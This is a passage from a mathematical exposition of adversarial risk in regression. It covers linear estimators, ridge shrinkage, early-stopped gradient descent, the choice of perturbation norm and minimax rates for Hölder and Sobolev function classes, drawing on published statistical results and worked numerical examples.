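Dohmatob and Scetbon extend the analysis to any norm and covariance matrix, but their results hold only up to constant factors. They ask how much accuracy an estimate must give up to bring its adversarial risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible. For Σ = I and ℓ2 attacks, the ridge estimate with λ = r² is w0/(1 + r²), which loses a fraction (r²/(1 + r²))² of the signal variance. At r = 0.5, the loss is 4%. This is the estimate with slope 0.8 in the table, and its adversarial risk is about 5% above the minimum.

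Requiring a more accurate estimate can greatly increase its adversarial risk. Suppose, as in a similar example in the paper, that there are 10,000 uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1/10,000, and that w0 has 100 coefficients equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1 is only a tenth of the length of a typical input, but because ‖w0‖2 is 10, it can move the true function's prediction by 1, which is ten times the prediction's standard deviation. The true function has R_r = 1, and the zero vector has R_r = 0.01. Any estimate whose root-mean-square error is at most half that of the zero vector must have length at least 5, and hence R_r of at least 0.25.

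### The cost of estimating the coefficients

Even below the lower threshold, where w0 minimises adversarial risk, estimation error raises adversarial risk more than standard risk. Let Σ = I, ‖w0‖2 = 1 and r = 0.5, and suppose the estimate differs from w0 by a vector of length 0.1 orthogonal to w0. The estimate has standard risk 0.01 and adversarial risk 0.343, which is 0.093 above the adversarial risk of w0. Most of this excess comes from the middle term of the formula, which is proportional to the length of the error rather than to its square. With d fixed, the standard risk of least squares falls like 1/n, but its expected excess adversarial risk falls only like 1/√n.

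Above the threshold the target itself changes. Write w* for the minimiser of R_r, which depends on Σ as well as on w0. Xing and colleagues study how well any estimator can recover w* when ‖w0‖2 is at most K and the eigenvalues of Σ lie between fixed positive limits. If d is small enough relative to n, the minimax rate for the expected squared distance from w* is of order

max(dσ²/n, dK²/n).

The first term is the usual error from noisy responses. The second comes from not knowing Σ, and it remains even when σ = 0, although noiseless data determine w0 once n ≥ d. The bound is for the least favourable radius, so it does not imply that every attack makes the problem harder. Below the lower threshold, w* equals w0, so noiseless data determine it too.

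The second term concerns only the inputs, so observations without responses can reduce it. With n₁ extra inputs, it becomes dK²/(n + n₁). For example, flats that have never been sold would help if their sizes and ages are on record.

Xing and colleagues attain the rate in two stages. They estimate w0 by least squares and Σ by the sample covariance, then put these estimates into the closed form and minimise it. If most of the true coefficients are zero, the lasso can replace least squares in the first stage. One simulation had 200 observations and 300 inputs, 10 of them with nonzero coefficients. At r = 0.5, with Σ known, the average adversarial risk was 6.11 using least squares in the first stage and 0.75 using the lasso. The lowest possible value was 0.25.

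A first-stage estimate with lower standard risk does not always lead to lower adversarial risk. In another simulation, with 50 inputs, no sparsity and 300 observations, using the lasso as the first-stage estimate gave lower adversarial risk at r = 0.5 (0.63 against 0.85). At r = 0.9 it gave slightly higher adversarial risk (0.89 against 0.87), although cross-validation had chosen the lasso penalty to minimise ordinary prediction error.

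### Stopping gradient descent early

Someone who minimises the ordinary squared error by gradient descent also gets shrunken coefficients if they stop early. Scetbon and Dohmatob analyse this with unlimited data. Starting from zero and taking very small steps, the coefficients after time t are

w(t) = (I − e^(−tΣ))w0.

If the inputs are uncorrelated, a coefficient whose input has variance v reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−tv) of its final value by time t. Under ridge regression, the fraction is v/(v + λ). Both fractions increase with v, and when λ is of order 1/t, the two estimates have similar adversarial risk.

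For ℓ2 attacks, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that stopping gradient descent at the best time gives an adversarial risk at most 1.6862 times the lowest possible, and exactly the lowest if Σ = I. In the example with variances 4 and 1/4 and r = 1.35, stopping at t ≈ 0.39 keeps 79% of the first coefficient and 9% of the second. The risk is then 1.30, about 1% above the minimum, whereas the theorem allows up to 69%. Running gradient descent to the end gives w0, whose risk grows like r², while the zero vector's risk doesn't change with r. The theorem assumes the best stopping time, which depends on r, w0 and Σ, so in practice the statistician has to estimate it.

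The guarantee fails for other norms. Take Σ = I and w0 = (0.1, 1), and suppose the attacker can choose any δ with √(δ_1²/100 + 100δ_2²) ≤ 1, which lets them change the first input by up to 10 and the second by up to 0.1. The first coefficient accounts for about 1% of the variance of the true function's predictions but almost all of their vulnerability. Setting it to zero gives the estimate (0, 1), which has an adversarial risk of 0.036. But because the inputs have equal variance, every point on gradient descent's path is a multiple of w0, and the best of these has a risk of 0.91, about 25 times as high. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that this ratio grows without limit as the attack becomes more lopsided, and that it can also do so under ℓ∞ attacks as the number of inputs grows.

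Rescaling the inputs before running gradient descent can fix this. For an attack limited by a weighted Euclidean norm, as in this example, a rescaling matched to the weights restores the factor of 1.6862. For ℓp attacks on uncorrelated inputs, a suitable rescaling and stopping time bring the risk within the factor of 1.112.

For other cases, Scetbon and Dohmatob propose a two-stage method that estimates w0 and Σ and then minimises the approximation (s + rD)². Under ℓ∞ attacks with uncorrelated inputs, the method shrinks each estimated coefficient towards zero by an amount inversely proportional to the variance of its input, and sets to zero any that would change sign. Both the rescaling and the two-stage method require the statistician to know the attacker's norm before fitting the model.

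## Choosing the neighbourhood and the norm

In the formula for linear models, the attack appears only in the term r‖w‖_dual, the radius times the dual norm of the coefficients. Changing the norm used to measure perturbations or the units of the features can therefore greatly change the adversarial risk, even with the same data, estimator and value of r.

### What each ball allows

An ℓ∞ ball lets every feature move by up to r at once, as rounding does. If a database records area and age to the nearest whole number, each can be off by up to half a unit, regardless of the error in the other.

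An ℓ2 ball of radius r limits the length of the whole change, so moving one feature leaves less room to move the others. If all d features move equally, each can move by at most r/√d. An ℓ2 ball suits map coordinates because the points within 50 metres of a recorded location form a disc, and rotating the map's axes doesn't change that disc.

An ℓ1 ball of radius r limits the sum of the absolute changes to the features. It favours changing few features, because spreading the change evenly over all d features allows only r/d for each. This ball suits tampering in which the effort adds up across features.

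### Units and scaling

Suppose a price model adds 10 thousand euros per square metre of floor area and subtracts 1 thousand per year of age. An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5 can move its predictions by up to 0.5 × √(10² + 1²) ≈ 5.0 thousand euros. If the area is recorded in square feet instead, the coefficient drops to about 0.93, but the predictions and R_0 stay the same. The same radius now moves predictions by at most 0.5 × √(0.93² + 1²) ≈ 0.68 thousand euros, because half a square foot is only about 0.046 square metres.

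Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give the rule for rescaling all features by the same factor. Dividing the inputs by η and multiplying the coefficients by η leaves the predictions unchanged, and an attack of radius r on the new inputs has the same effect as one of radius ηr on the old ones. Rescaling a single feature, as in the price model, also changes the ball's shape. A disc in square feet and years becomes a narrow ellipse when the area is converted to square metres.

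Standardising, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation, removes the dependence on units. If areas have a standard deviation of 25 square metres and ages one of 20 years, then r = 0.02 allows a change of 0.5 square metres or 0.4 years. But this assumes an attacker can change a feature more if it varies more across the data, and a seller's scope for misstating an area has little to do with how much flats differ in size. If the largest plausible error in each feature is known, dividing the feature by that error and setting r = 1 makes more sense.

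Standardising also ignores correlation. The Mahalanobis norm √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, accounts for it by measuring a change relative to how much the inputs vary in that direction. Suppose area and number of rooms are both standardised and have correlation 0.9. Raising both by 1 has length 1.03, whereas raising the area by 1 and lowering the number of rooms by 1 has length 4.47. The norm suits an attacker who has to avoid implausible combinations of inputs, but not independent measurement errors, which are as likely to go in opposite directions as in the same one.

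The dual of this norm is √(wᵀΣw), the standard deviation of the predictions. An attack of radius r can therefore shift any linear prediction by up to r times that standard deviation. Accuracy and vulnerability are now both weighted by Σ, so the calculation reduces to the case Σ = I. For normal inputs, the best linear estimate is a multiple of w0 and the thresholds are 0.80 and 1.25, whatever the covariance matrix. Scetbon and Dohmatob allow any positive-definite matrix in place of Σ⁻¹, which covers attacks whose allowed size in each direction is unrelated to the spread of the inputs.

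### A fixed number of features

For any change δ in d features,

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_1 and ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d·‖δ‖_∞.

The balls are therefore nested in the same way as the diamond, disc and square, and the ℓ∞ ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius √d·r. The adversarial risks follow the same order:

R_r (ℓ1) ≤ R_r (ℓ2) ≤ R_r (ℓ∞) ≤ R_{√d·r} (ℓ2).

If d is fixed, changing the norm has at most the effect of multiplying the radius by a constant. This is why Peng and Yang (2026) can state one minimax rate for every p from 1 to ∞. The attack adds a term of order r^(2 min(1,β)) to that rate, so multiplying r by √d multiplies the term by d^min(1,β). For Lipschitz functions this factor equals the number of features, so it is only 2 with two features but 10,000 with ten thousand features.

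The result also depends on taking the worst function in the class. Peng and Yang (2024) explain that a Hölder class limits variation equally in all directions, so for a ball of any shape, some function in the class varies along it as much as the class allows. But a given estimator can be much more vulnerable to one shape than to another.

### Many features

With d = 10,000 and r = 0.01, an ℓ∞ perturbation can have Euclidean length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, a hundred times the length an ℓ2 attack of the same radius allows. How much the extra length matters depends on how the estimator spreads its weight. Take two coefficient vectors of Euclidean length 1, one with all weights equal to 0.01 and one with all its weight on a single feature. The largest change an attacker can make to a prediction, r‖w‖_dual, is:

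| Attack norm | Equal weights | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| ℓ2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.01 |

If the features are independent standard normal variables, both functions' predictions have standard deviation 1. Suppose each is the true function for its own problem, so R_0 = 0. Under ℓ∞ attack, R_r is 0.0001 for the single feature and 1 for equal weights, which is no better than always predicting zero. Under ℓ2 attack, R_r is 0.0001 for both.

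Ribeiro and Schön give an example in which adding features improves accuracy and increases vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks. The response Y is standard normal, and each of the d features equals Y plus its own standard normal noise, all divided by √d. Giving every feature a coefficient of 1/√d averages out the noise, so the ordinary prediction error is 1/d. The coefficients have ℓ2 norm 1 but ℓ1 norm √d. At r = 0.1, the closed form for the output-aware risk P_r gives:

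| Features | Prediction error | P_r under ℓ2 attack | P_r under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 100 |

The last column grows because the features are divided by √d, which keeps the typical length of the input constant but shrinks each feature. A shift of 0.1 is 0.7 of a feature's standard deviation when d = 100 and 7 times it when d = 10,000. Without the division, the same predictor has coefficients of 1/d, so an ℓ∞ attack of this size moves its predictions by 0.1 however many features there are.

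The choice of norm can matter in a similar way for estimated coefficients. Ribeiro and Schön study the minimum-norm solution, the shortest coefficient vector that fits all n training responses exactly when the number of features d exceeds n. With uncorrelated features of variance 1, the solution's ℓ2 norm shrinks roughly in proportion to √(n/d) as features are added, so the model becomes harder to attack in the ℓ2 norm, but its ℓ1 norm hardly changes. With 100 observations, noise of variance 1 and true coefficients of length 1, their formula gives an ℓ2 norm of about 0.46 at 1,000 features and 0.14 at 10,000. The ℓ1 norm is between 11 and 12 in both cases if it is about 0.8√d times the ℓ2 norm, as their experiments suggest. They state the underlying relation between the norms as a conjecture.

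### Judging the radius against the inputs

Whether a radius of 0.01 is small depends on the typical size of an input. Dohmatob and Scetbon call an attack of radius r "genuinely small" if r divided by E‖X‖ tends to zero as the number of features d grows, with both measured in the attacker's norm. For standard normal features, E‖X‖ is about √d under ℓ2 and of order √(log d) under ℓ∞. With d = 10,000, E‖X‖ is about 100 under ℓ2 and 4 under ℓ∞.

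By this measure, an ℓ∞ attack with r = 0.01 is 0.25% of the size of a typical input. An ℓ2 attack of the same relative size has r = 0.25 and can move the predictions of both coefficient vectors in the first table by 0.25. The ℓ∞ attack can move them by 1 when the weights are equal and by 0.01 when one feature carries all the weight. Which attack does more damage therefore depends on the coefficients, even when the relative sizes match.

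The definition describes the limit as d grows, so a radius can satisfy it and still be large at a fixed d. Dohmatob and Scetbon, for example, count r = √(d/log d) as genuinely small under ℓ2. At d = 10,000 this radius is about 33, a third of the length of a typical input.

Their results for sparse coefficients show another difficulty. Take the earlier example of 10,000 uncorrelated features with standard deviation 0.01, of which 100 have a true coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. Without noise, the lowest possible adversarial risk is achieved, up to constant factors, by the true function below a critical radius and by the zero vector above it. At the critical radius, an attacker can move the true prediction by one standard deviation of that prediction, which is 0.1 here.

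| Attack norm | Critical radius | Typical size of an input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.1 | 80 | 0.13% |
| ℓ2 | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 | 0.04 | 2.5% |

Although the ℓ1 attack is the least conspicuous by this ratio, it can put the whole change of 0.1 into one feature, moving that feature by ten standard deviations. At its critical radius, the ℓ∞ attack moves each feature by a tenth of a standard deviation. The size of r relative to the spread of single features is therefore worth checking, as well as its size relative to the norm of a whole input.

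Whether the true function is a good estimate under attack can also depend on the norm. In another of Dohmatob and Scetbon's examples, the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the k-th true coefficient is 1/k. With 10,000 features, no noise and r = 1/log d ≈ 0.109, the true function has an adversarial risk of 0.019 under ℓ2 attack, the lowest of any linear estimate. Under ℓ∞ attack its risk is 1.13, because thousands of tiny coefficients add up to a large ℓ1 norm. Setting all but the first 20 coefficients to zero lowers the ℓ∞ risk to 0.34 and loses only 3% of the variance of f*(X).

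Shrinking all the coefficients by the same factor lowers the risk by less than 1% in this example. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that equal shrinkage is within a constant factor of optimal under ℓ∞ attack when the true coefficients are spread evenly over the features and the covariance matrix is well conditioned. In this example, a few coefficients account for most of the accuracy, while the many small ones account for most of the vulnerability.

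Unequal feature variances can make the true function vulnerable even to small ℓ2 attacks. Dohmatob and Scetbon let the variances fall like k^(−a), with a > 1, so that the length of a typical input stays bounded as features are added. The squared coefficients fall like k^(−b). If b > 1, the length of the coefficient vector also stays bounded, and the true function's adversarial risk is within a constant factor of the minimum. If b ≤ 1, that length grows without limit, and an attacker can exploit low-variance features that add little to accuracy. In simulations with 10,000 features, the adversarial risk of least-squares estimates approached that of the true function as the sample grew, whether the true function's risk was near the minimum or far above it.

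### Keeping perturbed inputs in the domain

Peng and Yang keep only the part of the ball inside the cube [0,1]^d, which rules out impossible values such as a negative floor area.

In high dimensions, almost every ball extends outside the cube. With uniform inputs and r = 0.01, an ℓ∞ ball lies wholly inside the cube with probability 0.98^d, which is 98% for one feature, 13% for a hundred and practically zero for ten thousand. Restricting the balls to the cube can still have little effect on the prediction. A feature can move up by r unless it is within r of 1, so on average it can move up by r − r²/2. For a linear estimator with equal weights, the restriction therefore reduces the largest upward change in the prediction by 0.5% on average.

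The restriction matters more when the inputs occupy only a thin part of the space. Suppose two features are always equal and f*(x) = x_1. The coefficient vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) both predict correctly at every input that can occur, so both have R_0 = 0. If x' must also have equal features, a Euclidean attack can move either prediction by at most 0.71r. If x' can be anywhere in the disc, the attack can move the first prediction by up to 0.71r and the second by up to 13.5r. The adversarial risks then differ by a factor of 362, even though no amount of data on the original inputs can distinguish the two estimates.

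The right version depends on the threat. A seller can report any combination of features that the form accepts, but a check that rejects inputs unlike any in the training data would justify the restricted version.

### Neighbourhoods that are not balls

Real perturbations need not fill a ball. For example, a seller may be able to alter only two entries on a form, or a sensor may only read too high. Peng and Yang's 2024 paper requires the shared set Δ of permitted shifts to be closed and contain zero, and x + δ to stay in the domain. With no other condition on Δ, their general theorem gives the minimax rate for the adversarial sup-norm risk as the ordinary sup-norm rate plus the largest error, over all functions in the class, that perturbations force even when the function is known completely.

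Let r be the greatest Euclidean distance between two shifts in Δ. To express that error as a power of the size of Δ for Hölder functions, they assume that Δ contains the whole line segment between some pair of its shifts at distance r. They also assume normal noise independent of X and an input density bounded away from zero and infinity.

The segment condition rules out cases where the attack fails because the longest shift is too long for the domain. Suppose the domain is [0,1] and Δ contains only 0 and 2. Then r = 2, but no input can move by 2 and stay in the domain, so the attack does nothing. If Δ contains the segment from 0 to 2, the attacker can use the shorter shifts.

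Balls in every ℓp norm satisfy the condition, and so do the non-convex, star-shaped sets that the same formula gives for p below 1. Sets that allow only a few features to change also satisfy it. If the attacker can change either of two features, but not both, by up to r, Δ is a cross of two line segments, which is neither convex nor two-dimensional.

Peng and Yang (2025) let the permitted set A(x) vary with the input and define r as the greatest distance from any x to a point in its A(x). Their upper bound on the minimax value of R_r holds for every such attack, provided that A(x) contains x and lies in the domain. The matching lower bound requires a "shift-in-at-least-one-direction attack". This means that, for some direction v shared by all inputs, the line through x in direction v meets A(x) in a segment that extends fixed fractions of r on either side of x, except where the domain ends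 first. One fraction may be zero, as for a sensor that only reads too high, but the segment's length must be of order r.

To see why one direction is enough, suppose f* rises steadily along v, and take two inputs x and z a distance cr apart in that direction. An attacker can present z to the estimator whether the true input is x or z, so the prediction at z misses one of the two correct values by at least half their difference, which is proportional to r. Pairing up most of the inputs in this way gives an average squared error of order r², even if f* is known. For β below 1, a zigzag with teeth of width about r and height about r^β replaces the steady slope. The argument doesn't use the other directions in A(x) or the points between its parts, so A(x) need not be full-dimensional or convex.

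R_r is an average over inputs, so movement has to be possible at most of them. Suppose a thermometer is exact except on the hottest 0.1% of days, when it can be off by 5 degrees. Then r = 5, but the fault is so rare that r greatly overstates its contribution to R_r. The adversarial sup-norm risk gives the fault full weight.

### Smoothness that differs by direction

Because a Hölder class limits variation equally in all directions, v doesn't affect the minimax rate. Many real functions are smoother along some axes than others. Peng and Yang's 2024 paper describes them with an anisotropic class, in which each feature has its own smoothness β_i between 0 and 1:

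|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L_1|x_1 − z_1|^(β_1) + … + L_d|x_d − z_d|^(β_d).

Let r_i be the largest difference between two permitted shifts in feature i. The attack then adds a term of order

max(r_1^(β_1), …, r_d^(β_d))

to the minimax sup-norm risk. This holds for any set of shifts under the same assumptions on the noise and the input density.

For example, let β_1 = 1 and β_2 = 1/2. If the attacker can move only the first feature, with r_1 = 0.01, the added term is of order 0.01. If the attacker can move only the second feature by the same amount, the added term is of order 0.1. The rate without an attack depends on the harmonic mean of the two smoothness values, which is 2/3. A class with smoothness 2/3 in every direction has the same rate without an attack, but its added term is of order 0.046 whichever feature the attacker moves. Using that class would therefore overstate the harm from attacks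 on the first feature and understate it for the second.

The choice among ℓp balls still doesn't affect the rate, because they all allow a shift of r along each axis. The rate depends on how far the set extends along the rough axes. In one pair of simulations, Peng and Yang use f*(x) = √x_1 + 0.1x_2 − 0.5, which is steep near x_1 = 0 and nearly flat in x_2. The permitted shifts form a rectangle that extends 4r either way along one axis and r/4 along the other. At r = 0.1, the largest change in f* is 0.63 if the long side lies along x_1 and 0.20 if it lies along x_2, although the rectangles have the same area. The simulated estimators, including local linear regression and a version with a ridge penalty, also did much worse under strong attacks along x_1.

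## The best achievable rate under adversarial risk

The minimax adversarial risk is the smallest worst-case R_r that any estimator can guarantee over a class of regression functions. Peng and Yang found its rate for Hölder classes in 2025. For a fixed number of inputs d,

inf over f̂ of sup over f* in H(β, L) of R_r ≍ r^(2 min(1,β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The theorem assumes sub-Gaussian noise, an input density on the cube bounded between two positive constants, and an attack that can shift the input in at least one direction, such as an attack within any ℓp ball. The constants hidden in ≍ may depend on β, L, d and the noise level, but not on n or r. For the adversarial L_q risk with finite q, the rate is r^(q min(1,β)) + n^(−qβ/(2β+d)).

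The first term is the order of the largest adversarial risk R_r(f*) that a true function f* in the class can have. The second is the ordinary L2 rate. More data reduces only the second term, so at a fixed radius the risk levels off above zero.

Smoothness beyond β = 1 improves the second term but not the first. Without an attack, a statistician can use extra derivatives by fitting a local polynomial, which removes the error due to the slope and curvature of f*. This works because they know where each training input lies. To correct for an attack in the same way, they would need to know how far the attacker moved the new input. Suppose f*(x) = x and r = 0.1. An input reported as 0.5 may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so its mean response may also be anywhere in that range, and knowing the derivatives of f* does not narrow it.

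### The critical radius

The two terms are equal at a critical radius. For β ≤ 1, setting r^(2β) = n^(−2β/(2β+d)) gives

r = n^(−1/(2β+d)).

For β > 1, setting r² = n^(−2β/(2β+d)) gives

r = n^(−β/(2β+d)).

An attack below the critical radius raises the minimax risk by at most a constant factor. The attack term dominates the risk above that radius. The critical radius is the same for every finite q because q multiplies both exponents.

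With β = 2, n = 10,000 and all constants ignored, the values are:

| Inputs | L2 rate | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00063 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.27 |

At r = 0.1 the attack term is 0.01, which is 16 times the L2 rate for one input but only about a seventh of the L2 rate for ten. An attack of this size adds little to the ten-input problem because the estimation error is already so large, not because the problem is more robust in any useful sense.

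The same calculation shows when more data stops being worth collecting. At r = 0.1, the L2 term shrinks to the size of the attack term at about 316 observations for one input and 10 million for ten inputs.

The critical radius rises with β up to β = 1 and then falls. With one input and n = 10,000, it is 0.01 at β = 1/2, 0.046 at β = 1 and 0.025 at β = 2, and it approaches 0.01 as β grows further. Up to β = 1, extra smoothness shrinks the attack term faster than the L2 term. Beyond β = 1, only the L2 term shrinks, so the attack term exceeds it at a smaller radius. Greater smoothness still doesn't make functions harder to estimate under attack, because neither term increases with β at any fixed r below 1.

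These figures are orders of magnitude, and the constants depend on L, among other things. Doubling the slope of a linear f* quadruples R_r(f*), so a class that allows steeper functions has a lower critical radius.

### An estimator that attains the rate

The earlier decomposition shows that R_r is at most 2S_r + 2R_r(f*). An estimator therefore attains the rate if its localized sup-norm risk S_r is small enough. A small L2 risk is not sufficient, as the example with e^n spikes showed.

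Peng and Yang use a piecewise local polynomial estimator. It divides the cube into equal cells whose sides are of order h, the bandwidth. For each cell, it takes the training points within distance h of the cell's centre and fits a polynomial of degree at least ⌊β⌋ to them by weighted least squares. The same polynomial then gives the prediction everywhere in the cell. Up to a constant, the bandwidth is

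h = max(r, n^(−1/(2β+d))).

A window may occasionally contain too few points to determine its polynomial. The estimator then adds a small ridge term to the least-squares problem, or predicts zero if the window is empty. Without a safeguard like this, rare samples could make the expected risk very large.

If each cell is at least r wide, a ball of radius r meets at most three cells along each axis, so an attacker can reach at most 3^d polynomials. Each polynomial has an expected squared error of order h^(2β) + 1/(nh^d) throughout its cell, by the usual balance of bias and variance. Taking the worst of a fixed number of polynomials increases this error by only a constant factor, so S_r has the same order.

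The last step is to substitute the bandwidth into the bias and variance parts of the error. When r is below n^(−1/(2β+d)), both parts equal the L2 rate. When r is larger, the bias part becomes r^(2β), which is at most of order r^(2 min(1,β)), and the variance part is smaller than the L2 rate. Adding R_r(f*) to the two parts gives the minimax rate.

For β > 1, the bandwidth starts to depend on r only when r is well above the critical radius. With β = 2, one input and n = 10,000, the critical radius is 0.025 and the standard bandwidth is 0.16. When r is between these two values, the attack dominates the minimax risk, but the standard bandwidth still achieves the best rate. The extra risk comes from the variation of f* itself, which smoothing the estimate more would not remove.

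Peng and Yang recommend widening the bandwidth in proportion to r for stronger attacks, but a rough calculation suggests that this isn't necessary to attain the rate. If the bandwidth h stays at n^(−1/(2β+d)), a ball of radius r > h intersects about (r/h)^d cells. Taking the worst of that many noisy fits multiplies the variance part by a factor of order log(r/h). But the attack term exceeds the L2 rate by a factor of at least (r/h)^(2β), which grows much faster than the logarithm. A statistician who knows β could therefore attain the rate without knowing r.

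### Why no estimator can do better

R_r is at least R_0, so the L2 rate is a lower bound on the minimax risk. For the attack term, Peng and Yang construct a base function f_0 in the Hölder class that varies by order r^min(1,β) within many of the balls.

For β ≤ 1, the graph of f_0 is a row of teeth along the attacked direction. Each tooth is 8r wide and consists of a flat bottom, a rise, a flat top and a fall, each 2r wide. With β = 1/2, L = 2 and r = 0.02, there are six teeth, each 0.16 wide and 0.2 high. Moving an input by 0.02 from the foot of a rise changes f_0 by 0.14.

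For β > 1, the slopes of such narrow teeth would change too abruptly for the class, so the base function is instead a single smooth rise across the cube, flat near both ends. A shift of r changes its value by an amount of order r throughout the middle.

The next step is to show that any accurate estimate of f_0 must vary within the balls too. Let X be uniform, let V(g) be the root mean square of the half-range of a function g, and let ‖g − f_0‖ be the root-mean-square difference between g and f_0. Peng and Yang prove that

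V(f_0) ≤ 3V(g) + 4‖g − f_0‖.

The proof considers an attacker who moves each input to a nearby point where f_0 is highest or lowest. Because f_0 has flat tops and bottoms, the attacker can spread out the moved inputs so that no region receives more than twice its original probability. If f_0 had pointed peaks, many inputs would land on a single point, where g could differ from f_0 without affecting ‖g − f_0‖.

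Now suppose f_0 is the true function and fix a training sample. As shown earlier, the root of the average worst squared error of f̂ is at least V(f̂) and at least ‖f̂ − f_0‖. Taking g = f̂ in the inequality, this root is at least V(f_0)/7, so

R_r ≥ V(f_0)²/49,

and V(f_0)² is of order r^(2 min(1,β)).

This bound holds for every training sample, even if the statistician knows that f_0 is the true function. Peng and Yang obtain both terms together from a family of functions close to f_0 that cannot be reliably told apart using n observations. Hou and colleagues give a shorter proof that bounds the risk below by each term separately, which is enough because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum.

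### The rate for the largest error

The corresponding result for the adversarial sup-norm risk came a year earlier. For Hölder functions and normal noise, Peng and Yang showed in 2024 that the minimax rate is

r^min(1,β) + (n/log n)^(−β/(2β+d)).

The logarithm raises the critical radius. With β = 2, one input and n = 10,000, it is about 0.061 instead of 0.025.

The upper bound uses a plug-in estimator, which replaces f* with an ordinary estimate f̃ in the midpoint function that is best when f* is known. The prediction at a reported input x' is halfway between the highest and lowest values of f̃ among the points from which the attacker could have reached x'.

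Let U be the sup-norm risk of f̃ without an attack, and let W be the smallest possible sup-norm error under attack when f* is known. Replacing f* with f̃ changes the highest and lowest values, and hence their midpoint, by at most the largest error of f̃, so the plug-in estimator's adversarial risk is at most U + W. No estimator can have a risk below W, or below its own risk without an attack. So for any function class, if f̃ is minimax without an attack, the plug-in estimator's worst-case risk is at most twice the best possible. The L2 theorem has no comparably explicit constant. However, the plug-in estimator requires full knowledge of the permitted shifts.

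Peng and Yang also compared the estimators in simulations. In one, with 200 observations, f* was the distance from the centre of the unit square. The plug-in estimator had an adversarial risk of 0.0221, against 0.0273 for local linear regression and 0.0271 for local linear regression with a ridge penalty. The penalty limits the slope of each local fit but not the differences between fits at neighbouring points, which an attacker can also exploit.

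Squaring the sup-norm bound gives an upper bound on the minimax value of R_r, with n/log n in place of n. In 2024 Peng and Yang did not know whether the logarithm was necessary. Their 2025 theorem shows that it is unnecessary when β is known.

### Unknown smoothness and unknown radius

In practice, the statistician rarely knows β or r, and Peng and Yang's adaptive estimator uses neither. It applies Lepski's method to a grid of candidate bandwidths. If two fits at the same point differ by more than noise can explain, the one with the larger bandwidth must be biased. At each point, the estimator therefore selects the largest bandwidth whose fit is within a tolerance of the fit at every smaller bandwidth. The tolerance for a smaller bandwidth h' is of order √(log n/(nh'^d)), roughly the noise in the fit at h'.

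The resulting R_r is at most of order

r^(2 min(1,β)) + (n/log n)^(−2β/(2β+d))

for all smoothness levels and radii up to any fixed limits. Only the second term has increased, by a factor of (log n)^(2β/(2β+d)). With β = 2 and n = 10,000, this factor is about 5.9 for one input and 1.9 for ten. When the attack is strong enough to dominate both versions of the second term, not knowing β costs nothing in the rate. There is no loss for the sup-norm risk either, since its minimax rate already includes the logarithm.

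Peng and Yang leave open whether every adaptive estimator must lose a logarithmic factor under R_r. Under the standard L2 risk, methods such as cross-validation can adapt to β without this loss, but for the error at a single fixed point it is unavoidable. R_r has something in common with both, because it averages over inputs but takes the worst error near each one.

### Sobolev functions

A Hölder class limits how sharply f* can change anywhere in the domain, while a Sobolev class limits its roughness on average. For a whole number s, the Sobolev class of smoothness s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s have a total mean square below some limit. A definition based on Fourier transforms extends this to fractional s. Functions in the class can have isolated sharp features, and if s ≤ d/2 they can be unbounded.

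Hou and colleagues prove that the minimax rate for R_r under Euclidean attacks is

r^(2 min(1,s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

This is the Hölder rate with s in place of β, and the same substitution gives the critical radii, but the estimators that attain the rate are different.

If s > d/2, every function in the class is bounded. Hou and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the roughness of the fitted function. They then replace the fit with the closest function in the Sobolev class. This step cannot move the fit further from f* in L2 distance, and it guarantees that the mean squared half-range is at most of order r^(2 min(1,s)). The construction requires knowing s and the limit that defines the class, but not r.

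If s ≤ d/2, the true function f* can have infinite adversarial risk because it can be unbounded near a point x_0. Inputs close to x_0 have positive probability, and an attacker can move any of them to a point where f* is as large as they like. A good estimator therefore must not reproduce f* too closely near x_0. Hou and colleagues remove all frequencies above 1/r from the fit, which smooths away detail finer than about r. This adds a squared L2 error of order r^(2s), which does not worsen the rate.

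That estimator needs to know r, and Hou and colleagues prove that no estimator can attain the rate at every radius without it. Their example is a function that behaves like log(−log‖x − x_0‖) near x_0 and belongs to the Sobolev class with s = d/2. If an estimator is built without using r and converges to this function in L2, its predictions near x_0 become arbitrarily large as n grows. For any fixed r, an attacker can move every input within r/2 of x_0 to points where the predictions are this large. The adversarial risk therefore grows without limit, whereas the minimax rate requires it to stay bounded.

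So in this example more data eventually makes the estimator worse under attack, but the effect would be very hard to observe. The double logarithm exceeds 3 only within about two billionths of x_0, and no realistic sample contains information about f* at that scale. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all n and r, but it implies little about samples of ordinary size. The obstacle doesn't arise for Hölder functions, which are bounded.

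Hou and colleagues also give an estimator that adapts to unknown s when r is known. Their bound on its risk is the minimax rate multiplied by (log n)^5. At n = 10,000 that factor is about 66,000, so the bound is informative only for enormous samples.

### Adversarial training and the minimax rate

The estimators above use clean training data and control their variation through local fits or smoothness penalties. The usual defence in practice is adversarial training, but Peng and Yang (2025) left open whether it attains the minimax rate.

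In Imaizumi's example, the L2 error of adversarial training stays above a positive constant at a fixed radius r. The minimax value of R_r also stays above a positive constant when r is fixed, so the example does not show whether adversarial training achieves the best rate. The harder test is whether its adversarial risk falls quickly enough to match that rate as r shrinks.

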